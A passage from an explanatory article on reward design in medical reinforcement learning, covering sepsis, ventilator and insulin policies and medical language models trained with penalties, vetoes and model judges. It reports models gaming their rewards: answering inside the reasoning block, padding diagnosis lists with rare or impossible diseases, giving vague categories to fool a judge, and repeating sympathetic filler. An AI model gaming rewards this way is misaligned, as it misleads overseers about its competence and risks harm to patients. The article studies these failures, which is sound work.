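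Designers could avoid most of these problems by rewarding only survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that such rewards are simpler and easier to specify correctly. But each patient then provides only one reward, so learning a policy takes more data, and estimates of how well it would work become noisier.

### Estimating results from old records

Those estimates come from off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance sampling, weights each recorded stay by how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same treatments, relative to the doctors. Suppose the doctors gave one dose to 20% of patients in a given state, and the new policy always gives it. Each window with that dose then multiplies the stay's weight by 5. If the doctors gave any other dose, the weight of the whole stay drops to zero. The estimate for the new policy is the weighted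 average of the recorded returns.

Few stays match a new policy throughout. With 18 windows and an 80% chance of agreement in each, only 1.8% of stays would count, or about 64 of the roughly 3,600 patients whom Raghu and colleagues set aside for testing. Real agreement can be much lower. Among patients who survived, the sepsis policies that Xu and colleagues trained chose the same combination of doses as the doctors only about 28% of the time. At that rate, about one 18-window stay in ten billion would match throughout.

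Raghu and colleagues used a method that fills the gaps with the returns that a learned model predicts. In their first results, the policy did better than the doctors. But because the policy always picks a single dose, the weights often fell to zero and the estimate depended mostly on the model's predictions. They warned that the estimates might be unreliable and that they couldn't easily give statistical guarantees. They also compared death rates directly and found that deaths among moderately ill patients were lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's. This wasn't true for the sickest patients, and they advised against relying on the policy for them.

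Both kinds of comparison can mislead if the records leave out something that doctors knew. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and those patients die more often, so less treatment will look better unless the state captures how ill each patient was. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) points to earlier sepsis studies in which a policy of giving no drugs had a high estimated value compared with normal care.

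Some published results look far more certain than this method allows. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a survival rate of 97.81% for its sepsis policy, compared with 83.26% for doctors. Wu and colleagues estimated the policy's return from old records and converted it into a survival rate, without treating any patients with the policy. For one of the simpler algorithms they tested, cutting the number of measurements in the state from 45 to 37 raised estimated survival from 89.35% to 96.48%. Removing eight measurements is very unlikely to prevent two thirds of the deaths, so the estimate probably depends more on the method than on the treatment.

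Off-policy evaluation is also limited because it estimates the return under whatever reward the designers give it. If they use the training reward, a policy that has learned to exploit that reward will get a high estimate.

### One ventilator policy, six weightings

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) tests whether policies that look good under one reward still look good under another, using records of 1,118 intensive-care stays by Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands. Every hour, the policy chooses the ventilator's oxygen concentration and its PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. Too little of either deprives the body of oxygen, while too much oxygen is toxic and too much pressure reduces the heart's output.

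The interim reward covers hourly changes in how well the lungs take in oxygen and remove carbon dioxide. The final reward covers death, length of stay and where the patient goes after leaving hospital. Nobody knows the right balance between them, so Roggeveen and colleagues trained models with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each, one that could choose any setting and one with a safety restriction. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 (12%) did well in off-policy evaluation. When the researchers re-evaluated those 17,182 under the five weightings not used to train them, only 9,635 (56%) still did well. All of them would have passed an ordinary evaluation, although the good results of nearly half depended on one choice of weighting.

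Any team with a weighted reward could easily run this test, but passing it is weak evidence that a policy is good. All six weightings combine the same measures, so a flawed measure affects all six. For instance, Roggeveen and colleagues used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because they had too little data on patients after discharge. The test also reuses the same patients for each weighting. With about 335 stays to evaluate 138,240 policies, some policies will look good by luck, and those that do under one weighting may also do so under the next.

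Roggeveen and colleagues found a problem in one model that its scores did not show. Its policies ranked in the top tenth and had positive results under every weighting, but a plot of the values it gave to each action showed a strong bias against one combination of fairly high pressure and 80–100% oxygen. A policy from this model would rarely suggest that combination, even for a patient who needed it, and the researchers thought this could rule the model out for clinical use.

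The safety restriction works like a simple shield. The ventilator settings form a grid of pressure bands and oxygen bands, and the policy can move only to a neighbouring square, including diagonally. A similar rule limits when it can recommend taking the patient off the ventilator. If the patient isn't on a ventilator, the policy can choose any action.

This restriction prevents sudden jumps without anyone having to set the size of a penalty. It doesn't prevent a steady drift in the wrong direction, since three hourly moves can cross all four pressure bands. It also blocks large changes that a patient urgently needs. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a doctor's decision can be better than the restricted policy's.

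### Stable patients who don't recover

Xu and colleagues, who designed the treatment reward with a penalty for each dose, claim that ordinary shaping rewards are flawed because a policy can collect them by keeping a patient "in a safe but non-improving state". One of their examples of a bad rule gives 1 point whenever average blood pressure is between 70 and 80. If the policy earns that point every hour and 100 more when the patient leaves alive, it gets 172 points for a three-day stay with good blood pressure and 340 for a ten-day stay.

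Xu and colleagues base their own reward on changes in a health score. The score adds up several measurements, such as lactate and heart rate, each rated from 0 to 1 by how close it is to healthy. Older measurements count for less, so a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago adds little. The whole score also shrinks as the stay goes on, so a patient whose condition stays the same loses points. A language model chose the measurements, which clinicians checked, and wrote the code for many candidate rewards. Xu and colleagues then picked the candidate that best balanced three correlations: with survival and stable SOFA scores, with recent measurements, and with improvement at low doses.

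The dose penalty may be too large in the published sample of this code for sepsis. The reward subtracts 0.5 points for each hour at the highest level of both drugs. If the health score is an average of its measurements, it can't rise by more than 1 point, so two hours at the highest doses would subtract as much as a complete recovery could add. The score also fades by half every 48 hours, so after 72 hours an improvement adds 35% of what it would have added at the start, while the drug penalty stays the same. This gives a policy less reason to treat patients who respond slowly. The training method kept policies fairly close to the doctors' actions, which may have limited the effect.

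Xu and colleagues tested the reward on 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 patients on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis. The table shows the estimated return of policies trained with different rewards, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
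| Health changes only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and health changes | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' reward | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

They summarise these results as improvements of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over the doctors. The percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and adding 100 points to every return would change them all. The advantage over the best existing reward is also much smaller than over the doctors. For sepsis, the confidence interval overlaps that of the policy trained on health changes alone. For dialysis, the four trained policies in the table fall within 5 points of one another, but their confidence intervals are all more than 25 points wide.

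Xu and colleagues calculated the return with rewards written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than by counting survivors. Using a separate model avoids scoring each policy with its own training reward, but the two language models' rewards may well rest on similar assumptions about what to reward in medical care. If both penalise vasopressors too heavily, a policy that uses them too little will score well. Similarly, the doctors' low score may show only that they weren't trying to maximise DeepSeek-R1's formula.

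The evidence that policies trained on ordinary rewards keep patients stable without helping them recover is just as indirect. Xu and colleagues inferred this from two results, without observing any policy doing it. Ordinary shaping rewards correlated well with survival but poorly with efficient improvement, and the policies trained on them had lower returns for ventilation and dialysis. The dialysis difference is less than 1 point. The ventilation difference is larger than the uncertainty, but a low return doesn't show what the policy did. The claim is plausible for any reward that gives points for each hour of stability. It fits the 2017 sepsis reward less well, because that one mostly rewards change and slightly penalizes an unchanged SOFA score.

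### Simulated patients who leave too soon

Looking at what a policy does to individual patients can reveal more than its return. Ji and colleagues reproduced a well-known sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Its reward is 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and -100 if not, with no intermediate penalties. The learning method sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and estimates from the records how each of the 25 treatments moves patients between groups. The resulting model can simulate a patient's stay under any policy.

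Ji and colleagues looked for cases where the policy chose surprisingly aggressive treatment or the model predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then compared those patients' simulated stays with the doctors' notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her group 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. Only six patients in the group had received that treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived. The algorithm therefore assigned the rare treatment a value of 100 points and the usual one about 84. But if both treatments had a true survival rate of 92%, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

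The original method ignored treatments with fewer than five records, but this treatment had just enough to be included. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in the 100 groups where the policy's choice was rarest, with an average of 6.4 records each. In 99 of these groups, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87, including a large dose in 49.

The reward didn't cause these doses, so a higher minimum number of records, or a rule that keeps the policy near the doctors' usual choices, would address the fault more directly than a penalty for vasopressors. In the surgery patient's group, the penalty would have to exceed 16 points to change the decision, and it would then also discourage vasopressors for patients who need them.

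Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, describe the same fault in a sepsis simulator from *Sepsis World Model* (2019). Some treatments appeared only a few times in its data and always ended well, so in the simulator they became "silver bullets" that guaranteed success. One version of the simulator's reward penalises extreme doses. Liventsev and colleagues call this penalty a form of confirmation bias, because it builds current practice into a tool for finding new treatments, but they accept that this overfitting made it necessary.

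The simulated stays of Ji and colleagues also ended implausibly. Doctors normally take patients off vasopressors and then watch them for a while before they leave intensive care. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end in 4.9% of the recorded stays and 52.8% of the simulated ones.

The original study's data preparation partly explains this. It cut every record after 20 windows and attached the final reward at that point, as if the stay had ended. The model had no way to represent this cut-off, so it learned that a stay could end at almost any time, even for a patient in critical condition. The 100 points were an appropriate reward for survival, but the data preparation gave them for reaching the end of a record. The cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because only 10.3% of the survivors' records that were cut short ended with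 the patient on a vasopressor. Ji and colleagues also suspect the four-hour windows. Each window records only the highest dose, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last window still appears to leave while taking it.

The clearest candidate for a fault in the reward is the case of another patient, who had advanced lung cancer. He survived in every simulation of his stay, although fluid and vasopressors could not treat his tumour. The state didn't include the cancer, which is a fault in the data. But the patient, his family and his doctors later chose to keep him comfortable rather than continue aggressive treatment. Ji and colleagues note that his doctors may already have had comfort in mind during the recorded stay, while the policy's only objective was survival. Better data would have corrected the prediction, but it would not have changed that objective.

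Their method depends on a doctor reading the notes, and they deliberately chose extreme cases, so we can't tell from the two patients how common such faults are. The counts across all the simulations are stronger evidence, but neither the cases nor the counts show how the policy would have affected real patients.

### Insulin penalties and unfamiliar patients

With a simulated patient, researchers can see what a policy's doses do. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) introduces a simulator for type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Like the glucose simulator Pan and colleagues used, it models how a patient responds to insulin. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend insulin, a meal, both or neither.

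The main part of the reward compares two forecasts of the next two hours, one with the recommended action and one without, and pays for any reduction in risk. Kwon and colleagues added several smaller terms to discourage unnecessary treatment. The main ones are:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each unit of insulin | −0.005 |
| Each dose or meal | −0.005 |
| A dose less than 30 minutes after the last one | −0.01 |
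| Doing nothing while glucose is between 90 and 140 mg/dL | +0.2 |
| Doing nothing while glucose is above 180 mg/dL | −0.005 for each mg/dL above 180 |
| Glucose so extreme that the episode ends early | −2 for each remaining step |

The per-unit penalty for insulin matters little. With glucose at 120, a one-unit dose loses 0.01 points to this penalty and also forfeits the 0.2 points for doing nothing, which is 20 times as much. Doubling the per-unit penalty would hardly change the policy's incentives in this range. With glucose at 280, the reward function deducts 0.5 points for each step without treatment, and even the smallest dose avoids that deduction. A policy could in principle give token doses to avoid it, though they would do little to reduce the forecast risk, which is where most of the reward should come from.

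The penalty for ending early deals with the problem of the wolf that ran into boulders. A policy that lets glucose reach a fatal level loses 2 points for every step left in the episode. Staying alive and doing nothing loses fewer points per step until glucose is above 580, so ending the episode early almost never gives a higher total reward.

Kwon and colleagues compared the reward with the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180, a standard clinical measure that the reward doesn't use directly. Policies with higher rewards also kept glucose in this range for more of the time, so there is no sign that they were exploiting the small terms. Most studies of hospital records can't offer evidence this strong.

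The policies also had to keep a separate cost below a limit. This cost rises when glucose is too high, and faster when it is too low. Kwon and colleagues trained the policies with eight algorithms designed for such limits, including the Lagrangian version of PPO. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested it on nine others in the same age group whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

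Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's glucose in range 83 to 89% of the time. With the new patients, this fell to between 74 and 78%, and a standard index of risk from high and low glucose rose by more than a third. (The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range only 37% of the time even with the training patient.) The policies did worse because their penalties and limits had shaped them to suit one patient's body, and a dose that is safe for one person can be too much for another, not because they were gaming the penalties. Training on a single patient is a severe test, which Kwon and colleagues chose because data on individual patients is often scarce. The performance of a policy trained on many patients might drop less.

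They also tried adding a shield after training. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the policy's most likely doses and makes the policy less likely to choose those that would take glucose too low or too high. Because the forecast adapts to each patient's recent history, the shield can partly correct for patients whose physiology differs from those in training. In simulated patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised the Lagrangian PPO policy's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%.

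The same policy gained only 4 points for type 2 patients without a pump, and their glucose levels became more variable. The shield also did little for the worst policies, because it can only choose among the doses they propose. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse than having no shield. It gave a large dose of insulin when glucose was high, which pushed glucose too low, and then called for food, which raised it again.

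## How do medical language models get round their penalties?

Developers who train a language model on medical exam questions often want it to show its reasoning so that a doctor can check it. They usually tell the model to write its reasoning in one marked block and the letter of its answer in another. This counts as training on verifiable rewards because a program can compare the letter with the exam key. However, the program can't easily check whether the first block contains any reasoning.

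*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes two ways that Med-RLVR, a model with 3 billion parameters, got round this instruction. Zhang and colleagues had seen both earlier that year. Sometimes the model put its answer straight into the reasoning block, and sometimes it reasoned outside the block. In an example of the first, a man has had itchy, watery eyes for a week, and the reasoning block contains a single sentence that names ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. In an example of the second, the model works through the possible causes of a woman's abdominal pain step by step, but outside the reasoning block.

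The first fault is more serious because it leaves a doctor with no reasoning to check. The second is closer to a failure to follow instructions than to reward hacking, since the reasoning is still there to read.

### Penalties for missing or misplaced reasoning

Bin Tarek and Beheshti added a penalty for each fault:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × misplaced text

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, although that is the main case the penalties are meant to discourage.

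To detect an early answer, one detector converts the reasoning block and each of a set of phrases, such as "the correct answer is", into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the phrase most similar to the block. If the similarity, which is at most 1, exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. The other detector counts the words before the reasoning block and applies a fixed penalty if there are too many.

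Both detectors have gaps. The first compares the block as a whole, so a model could probably lower the similarity by surrounding an early answer with medical-sounding filler. The second does not check text after the block.

The penalty weights are also low. An early answer loses at most 0.5 points, so a right answer with no reasoning still earns at least 0.5, more than a carefully reasoned wrong one. A penalty this small can fail to stop cheating on programming tests, where the model may have no honest way to pass. Here the model can earn the full point by writing some reasoning before its right answer, so even a small penalty is an incentive to do so. But any text that doesn't look like an early answer avoids the penalty, whether or not the model used that text to choose its answer.

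Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. They then tested them on 200 more questions from the same set and 200 less familiar health questions from another. The table shows the share of responses that the detectors flagged:

| Model and test questions | Untrained | Trained without the penalties | Trained with the penalties |
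|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exam questions | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, unfamiliar questions | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama, exam questions | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama, unfamiliar questions | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The penalties seem to have worked for Qwen, whose accuracy on the exam questions also rose from 34% to 40%. They roughly halved Llama's rate on the exam questions but left it above the untrained model's. On the unfamiliar questions, Llama's rate rose from 0.32 to 0.36 and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Bin Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the broader knowledge these questions require, but with 200 questions, the rise in the rate could easily be chance.

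An untrained model can't have learned to exploit a reward it never received, so the paper's term "hacking rates" doesn't fit these figures. Untrained Qwen got only 10% of the four-option exam questions right, less than half the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to use the required format at all.

A bigger problem is that the test used the same detectors as the penalty. If a model had learned to disguise an early answer with filler, this would have counted as an improvement. In a further test with various thresholds, the early-answer detector flagged at most 1% of responses even without the penalties, while the word counter flagged 13%. With the penalties, these figures fell to 0% and 2%. So nearly all of the improvement was in where the model put its text, which is a less serious fault than answering early.

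Human reviewers can spot filler that a detector misses. Fifteen people made 150 comparisons and chose the penalised Llama's responses over the untrained model's more than five times as often as the reverse. However, this doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training, which would have required comparing the penalised model with the one trained without penalties.

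### A charge for every question

A model that talks to patients has to decide what to ask and when to stop, whereas an exam question comes with all the facts needed to answer it. Developers can discourage needless questions by penalizing the model for each one it asks, much as the designers of the simulated wolf penalized it for every second.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this with three simulated tasks: reviewing a request for more medication, deciding what to do about chest or abdominal pain, and choosing how strongly to treat a patient at risk of both blood clots and bleeding. Each simulated patient has a hidden level of risk and a set of findings, such as low blood pressure, that are either present or absent. The model can ask about one finding at a time before it chooses an action. Its reward is

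U − 0.03n

where U is the value of the action for that patient and n is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81.

Because Murphy and Saenz designed the simulation, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. This policy calculates how each possible answer would change the best action, and stops asking when no question is expected to gain more than the 0.03 points deducted for it. For one patient with chest pain, it asks about a blood marker of heart damage, the heart tracing, breathlessness and blood pressure. All four are abnormal, so it chooses emergency treatment and scores 0.83 points.

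They trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters. In the medication task, it first learned from 800 example conversations and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The value in this table is the average reward per conversation:

| Stage of training | Overall value | Questions asked | Value for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 2.2 | 0.151 |
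| After the example conversations | 0.318 | 2.8 | 0.195 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 1.3 | 0.032 |

Training on the examples made the model ask more questions, which helped high-risk patients but lowered the average score. Reinforcement learning then raised the average but left high-risk patients worse off than with the untrained model. Only 7 of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so their loss of 0.163 points lowered the overall average by 0.019, and gains among the other patients outweighed this.

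Murphy and Saenz attribute the higher average to fewer questions, but asking 1.5 fewer questions directly accounts for only 0.045 points of the 0.113-point rise. The rest must have come from final actions that scored higher on average, presumably for the lower-risk patients.

One of Murphy and Saenz's measures, coverage, did not show the decline. It counts a patient as covered if at least one of 12 attempts earns a reward within 0.03 points of the best policy's. Coverage of high-risk patients stayed at 100% after reinforcement learning. But if a model meets that threshold in only one attempt in five, the patient would still count as covered about 93% of the time. Murphy and Saenz warn about this and don't count the 100% result as a success.

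The chest and abdominal pain task had a similar result. Reinforcement learning raised the overall value from 0.251 to 0.285, but the value for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The average number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8, while the best policy asks 3.9. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best policy asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and earns 0.83 points. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17.

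These figures are averages over three training runs, but the test included only two high-risk patients. The fall in their value therefore shows that this failure can happen, but it is a poor estimate of how often it does. The medication results come from a single run.

The policy that earns the most on average asks about twice as many questions as the model does under the same charge, so the model's behaviour is not reward hacking in the strict sense. Training ended with a policy that asks too few questions and earns less than it could, as also happened with the wolf that ran into boulders before it had learned to hunt. Murphy and Saenz used the same charge throughout, so their results can't show how much of the decline it caused or whether a smaller charge would have prevented it.

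### A bonus for useful questions

Murphy and Saenz also tried paying the model for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the patient's risk is known and highest when every level of risk is equally likely. During training, the model earned an extra

w × (entropy before the answer − entropy after it)

for each question, where w is the weight of the bonus. If the model repeats a question, it earns no bonus and still pays the charge.

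These terms telescope, as in potential-based shaping, but the potential isn't zero at the end, so the bonus can change which policy is best. Murphy and Saenz don't claim that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

In the chest and abdominal pain task, the bonus raised the overall value from 0.285 to 0.313. The value for the two high-risk patients rose from 0.098 to 0.157, which is about what it was before training. The 35 moderate-risk patients provide better evidence, and their coverage rose from 38% to 67%. The model still asked only 2.1 questions on average, about half as many as the best policy.

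In the medication task, the bonus helped only briefly. Early in training, the value for high-risk patients was 0.205 with the bonus and −0.007 without it. By the end, the two were almost the same, at 0.043 and 0.032.

The weight of the bonus matters a lot in the third task, which is choosing how strongly to treat a patient. The best policy in this task asks 2.77 questions on average.

| Bonus weight | Questions asked | Conversations with one question | Overall value | Value for patients at high risk of clots |
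|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

A useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33. If the reward weights this reduction by 0.1, the question earns a bonus of 0.033, just above the 0.03 penalty for asking it. With a weight of 0.03, the bonus is only a third of the penalty. With a weight of 0.2, it is more than twice the penalty, so the model gains reward by asking informative questions even when no answer could change the treatment.

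At a weight of 0.1, 62% of conversations contained only one question, so the others must have averaged about 5.4, in a task with only six findings to ask about. The overall average looks almost perfect because the model asked too little in some conversations and asked about nearly everything in others. The untrained model had almost the same average and much the same mixture.

The weight of 0.1 also gave a lower overall value than no bonus. This may be partly because there was little to gain, since the best policy earns only 0.075 points more than always choosing the best single treatment without asking anything.

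The value for patients at high risk of clots was highest when the model asked the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz read the conversations from the run without a bonus and found that the model was choosing aggressive treatment with little information. This suits patients likely to develop clots but can harm those likely to bleed. Reporting a separate score for one high-risk group is useful, but a policy can raise that score at the expense of another group. Only 6 of the 60 patients were at high risk of clots, and each weight had a single training run.

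Another version trained the model to gather information and choose an action in separate steps. In the chest and abdominal pain task, the model covered both high-risk patients at its best point in training, but Murphy and Saenz chose that point using the test patients. At that point, it also covered only 4% of low-risk patients, compared with 48% before training, because it kept asking questions when it should have stopped. By the end of training, it covered only one of the two high-risk patients and asked 5.0 questions on average.

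Reinforcement learning didn't reliably repair gaps in the example conversations either. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples for the chest and abdominal pain task and tested the resulting model on 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk. Its value was good overall, at 0.337, but −0.285 for the high-risk patients. Further training with the bonus raised the high-risk value to 0.092, but coverage of those patients fell from 100% to 14%. The model avoided the worst outcomes more often but rarely did what the best policy would do.

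### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

Models that suggest several diagnoses can also game the way a grader scores the list. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. The model lists up to ten possible diagnoses and the tests that would help to choose between them. A larger language model judges whether the right diagnosis is on the list. If it is in position i, the reward is

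exp(−i/τ) / [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−m/τ)]

where m is the length of the list and τ (tau) sets how quickly the reward falls with position. For cases without test results, τ is 0.8. With five diagnoses on the list, the right one then earns 0.71 points in first place, 0.20 in second and less than 0.01 in fifth.

Hua and colleagues identified two ways of gaming the judge. One was to add rare diseases to every case to raise the chance of a match, sometimes including a disease that was impossible for a patient of that sex. The other was to give a category so broad that the judge accepted it as a match for many diseases.

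Adding diseases to the list barely lowers the reward under this formula. If the right diagnosis is already first, extending the list from five to ten lowers the reward by about 0.001. A correct guess in sixth place also earns only about 0.001, but with GRPO even that can count as a clear success if every other attempt in the group misses the diagnosis and the attempts are otherwise equal.

A simpler reward, which gives 1 point if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the list, creates a stronger incentive to add diseases. When Hua and colleagues tried it, the lists averaged 9.6 diagnoses, close to the limit of ten, compared with 7.4 under their own reward. The longer lists were no more likely to include the right diagnosis (62.4%, compared with 64.8% for the shorter lists).

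A model can earn a higher reward by being vague. If the judge accepts a broad category as a match, the model gets a full point for listing only that category.

Hua and colleagues discourage both tricks by counting a flagged answer as a miss and subtracting another 0.3 points. The judge flags diagnoses that conflict with the facts of the case or with basic medical knowledge. It also checks for vagueness by comparing each diagnosis with the diseases that the original case report listed as alternatives to the right one. A diagnosis that matches most of these is probably too vague, since a specific one shouldn't match many. However, only 384 of the 959 training cases came with such a list.

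The size of the penalty matters less than how often the judge catches vague answers. If a vague answer earns 1 point when the judge doesn't flag it and loses 0.3 when it does, the judge has to flag more than 77% of vague answers before they score worse on average than a plain miss. Hua and colleagues don't report how often the judge flags them, and they didn't train a version without the penalty, so it isn't clear how well the penalty worked. They also tried a smaller judge with 7 billion parameters, which made serious counting errors and wrong judgements.

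### Safety vetoes

Another approach is to let safety override the rest of the score. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients. A separate language model scores every reply from −5 to 5 on eight qualities. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each have a weight of 1.0, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to an expert's standard 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. The reward is normally the weighted sum divided by its maximum, 31. But if the safety score is negative, the reward is −1.0 whatever the other scores are. If safety is not negative but reasoning or accuracy is, the reward is −0.75.

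In one test case, a patient who had been ill with bronchitis for a month mentioned taking over-the-counter medicines. The model asked about humidifiers and chest tightness but not which medicines the patient was taking. The judge gave this reply 4 for accuracy and 3 for reasoning, but −2 for safety because of the risk of a drug interaction. The weighted sum would have given it a reward of 0.33, but with the veto it got −1.0.

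The veto solves a weighting problem within a single reply. The worst possible reply that avoids a veto scores about −0.52, so no amount of empathy can make an unsafe reply score better than a safe one.

A model can still exploit qualities that the veto doesn't cover. Early in training, the model repeated sympathetic statements that raised its empathy score but contained little useful information, though its replies weren't unsafe. Lai and colleagues responded by adjusting the veto and the weights, and they report that the changes worked in later checks.

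They also trained a version without the veto. On their 500 test cases, 1.8% of replies had a negative safety score without the veto and 0.8% with it. If each case counts once, that is nine cases versus four. The evaluator was also their own, so the test again resembles the training reward. The veto made a smaller difference on the emergency cases in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a different judge, where the model scored 54.4 with it and 52.7 without it.

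He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, used a similar veto for a model that teaches groups of medical students. A negative score for factual accuracy, patient safety or the required format replaces the whole reward with a large penalty. The share of replies vetoed fell from 8–12% early in training to under 2% later. The researchers interpret this as the model learning the limits, but it could also mean that the model learned what their judge would accept.

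The comparison between tutors with and without the veto is more convincing. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the finished tutors from 1 to 10 on medical professionalism and safety. The veto raised this score from 6.92 to 8.26 on one set of cases and from 7.15 to 8.53 on another, while the teaching scores hardly changed. Three medical education experts also gave the tutor high marks for safety, but they didn't rate the version without the veto.

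### Does a veto move the problem to the judge?

A veto makes small differences in the judge's scores matter much more. In the weighted sum used by Lai and colleagues, one point of safety is worth about 0.03, but with a veto, a drop from 0 to −1 in the bronchitis reply's safety score lowers its reward from 0.39 to −1.0. Somebody has to decide what counts as a negative score, and the judge has to apply that decision consistently.

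The penalty's size also matters when the judge's decision is uncertain. Suppose a reply with specific advice earns 0.6 points if it passes, while a bland but harmless one always earns 0.3. With a veto of −1.0, the specific advice earns more on average as long as its chance of a veto is below about 19%. With a veto of −5, the limit falls to about 5%. A larger veto therefore makes the model more cautious, even about advice the judge would be wrong to veto.

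Lai and colleagues score each turn of a conversation, and their stated aim is to maximise the total reward. If training simply adds up the scores, the model can also make up for an unsafe reply by talking for longer. Nine good replies at 0.7 points each and one vetoed reply would earn 5.3 points, more than the 4.9 points for seven good replies. Lai and colleagues compare their veto to shielding, but unlike a shield, it only changes the reward during training, so the finished model can still send an unsafe reply.

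The judge used in the paper is not very reliable. Its rankings had a correlation of about 0.24 with those of two doctors on 40 cases, and about 0.52 with those of GPT-4.1. The paper presents these figures as support for the judge, but 0.24 is weak support for one whose safety score can override all the others.

Judges can also disagree widely on a simpler question, such as whether a list contains the right diagnosis. Hua and colleagues used three language models to grade the lists that another diagnostic model, DiagAgent-14B, produced for 110 English-language cases. The share of lists graded as containing the right diagnosis was 65.5% with one judge, 53.6% with another and 44.5% with the third. In a smaller check of 50 cases, the judges agreed better with a human expert, though they still differed from the expert on some.

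A stronger judge would make fewer of these errors, but developers would still need a way to find the rest. Lai and colleagues noticed the repetitive sympathy because, during training, they read about 50 conversations a day that the judge had scored highly.

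## Why is a gamed penalty more serious in medicine?

The developers were reading their medical model's conversations with simulated patients when they noticed it repeating sympathetic phrases, so nobody was harmed. With real patients, somebody would have received the unhelpful replies before the developers noticed the problem. The argument for greater concern in medicine combines several claims of varying strength, some of which apply equally to self-driving cars.

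### Harm that nobody can undo

An agent in a boat-racing game can start again after its boat catches fire, but a patient's death is permanent. The patient also has no say in how the reward weighs that death against everything else. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) retrained the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They subtracted 30 points for each decision they classed as unsafe. They chose that number by trial and error because it was large enough to change the policy.

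If the retrained version kept the original rewards of 100 points for survival and −100 for death, then, ignoring discounting, the 30-point penalty for one unsafe decision equals the loss from a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. Seven unsafe decisions in one stay would subtract 210 points, more than the 200-point difference between survival and death. Festor and colleagues may not have intended these trade-offs, but training would still optimize the policy according to them.

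Patients don't choose the safety penalty, which makes gaming it worse in a hospital than in a video game. The same problem exists in other work in which people can die. Pedestrians, for example, don't choose a self-driving car's crash penalty.

### Loopholes that don't appear in the records

Engineers discovered the circling boat by watching it. Old hospital records can't show the result of a trick that no doctor ever tried.

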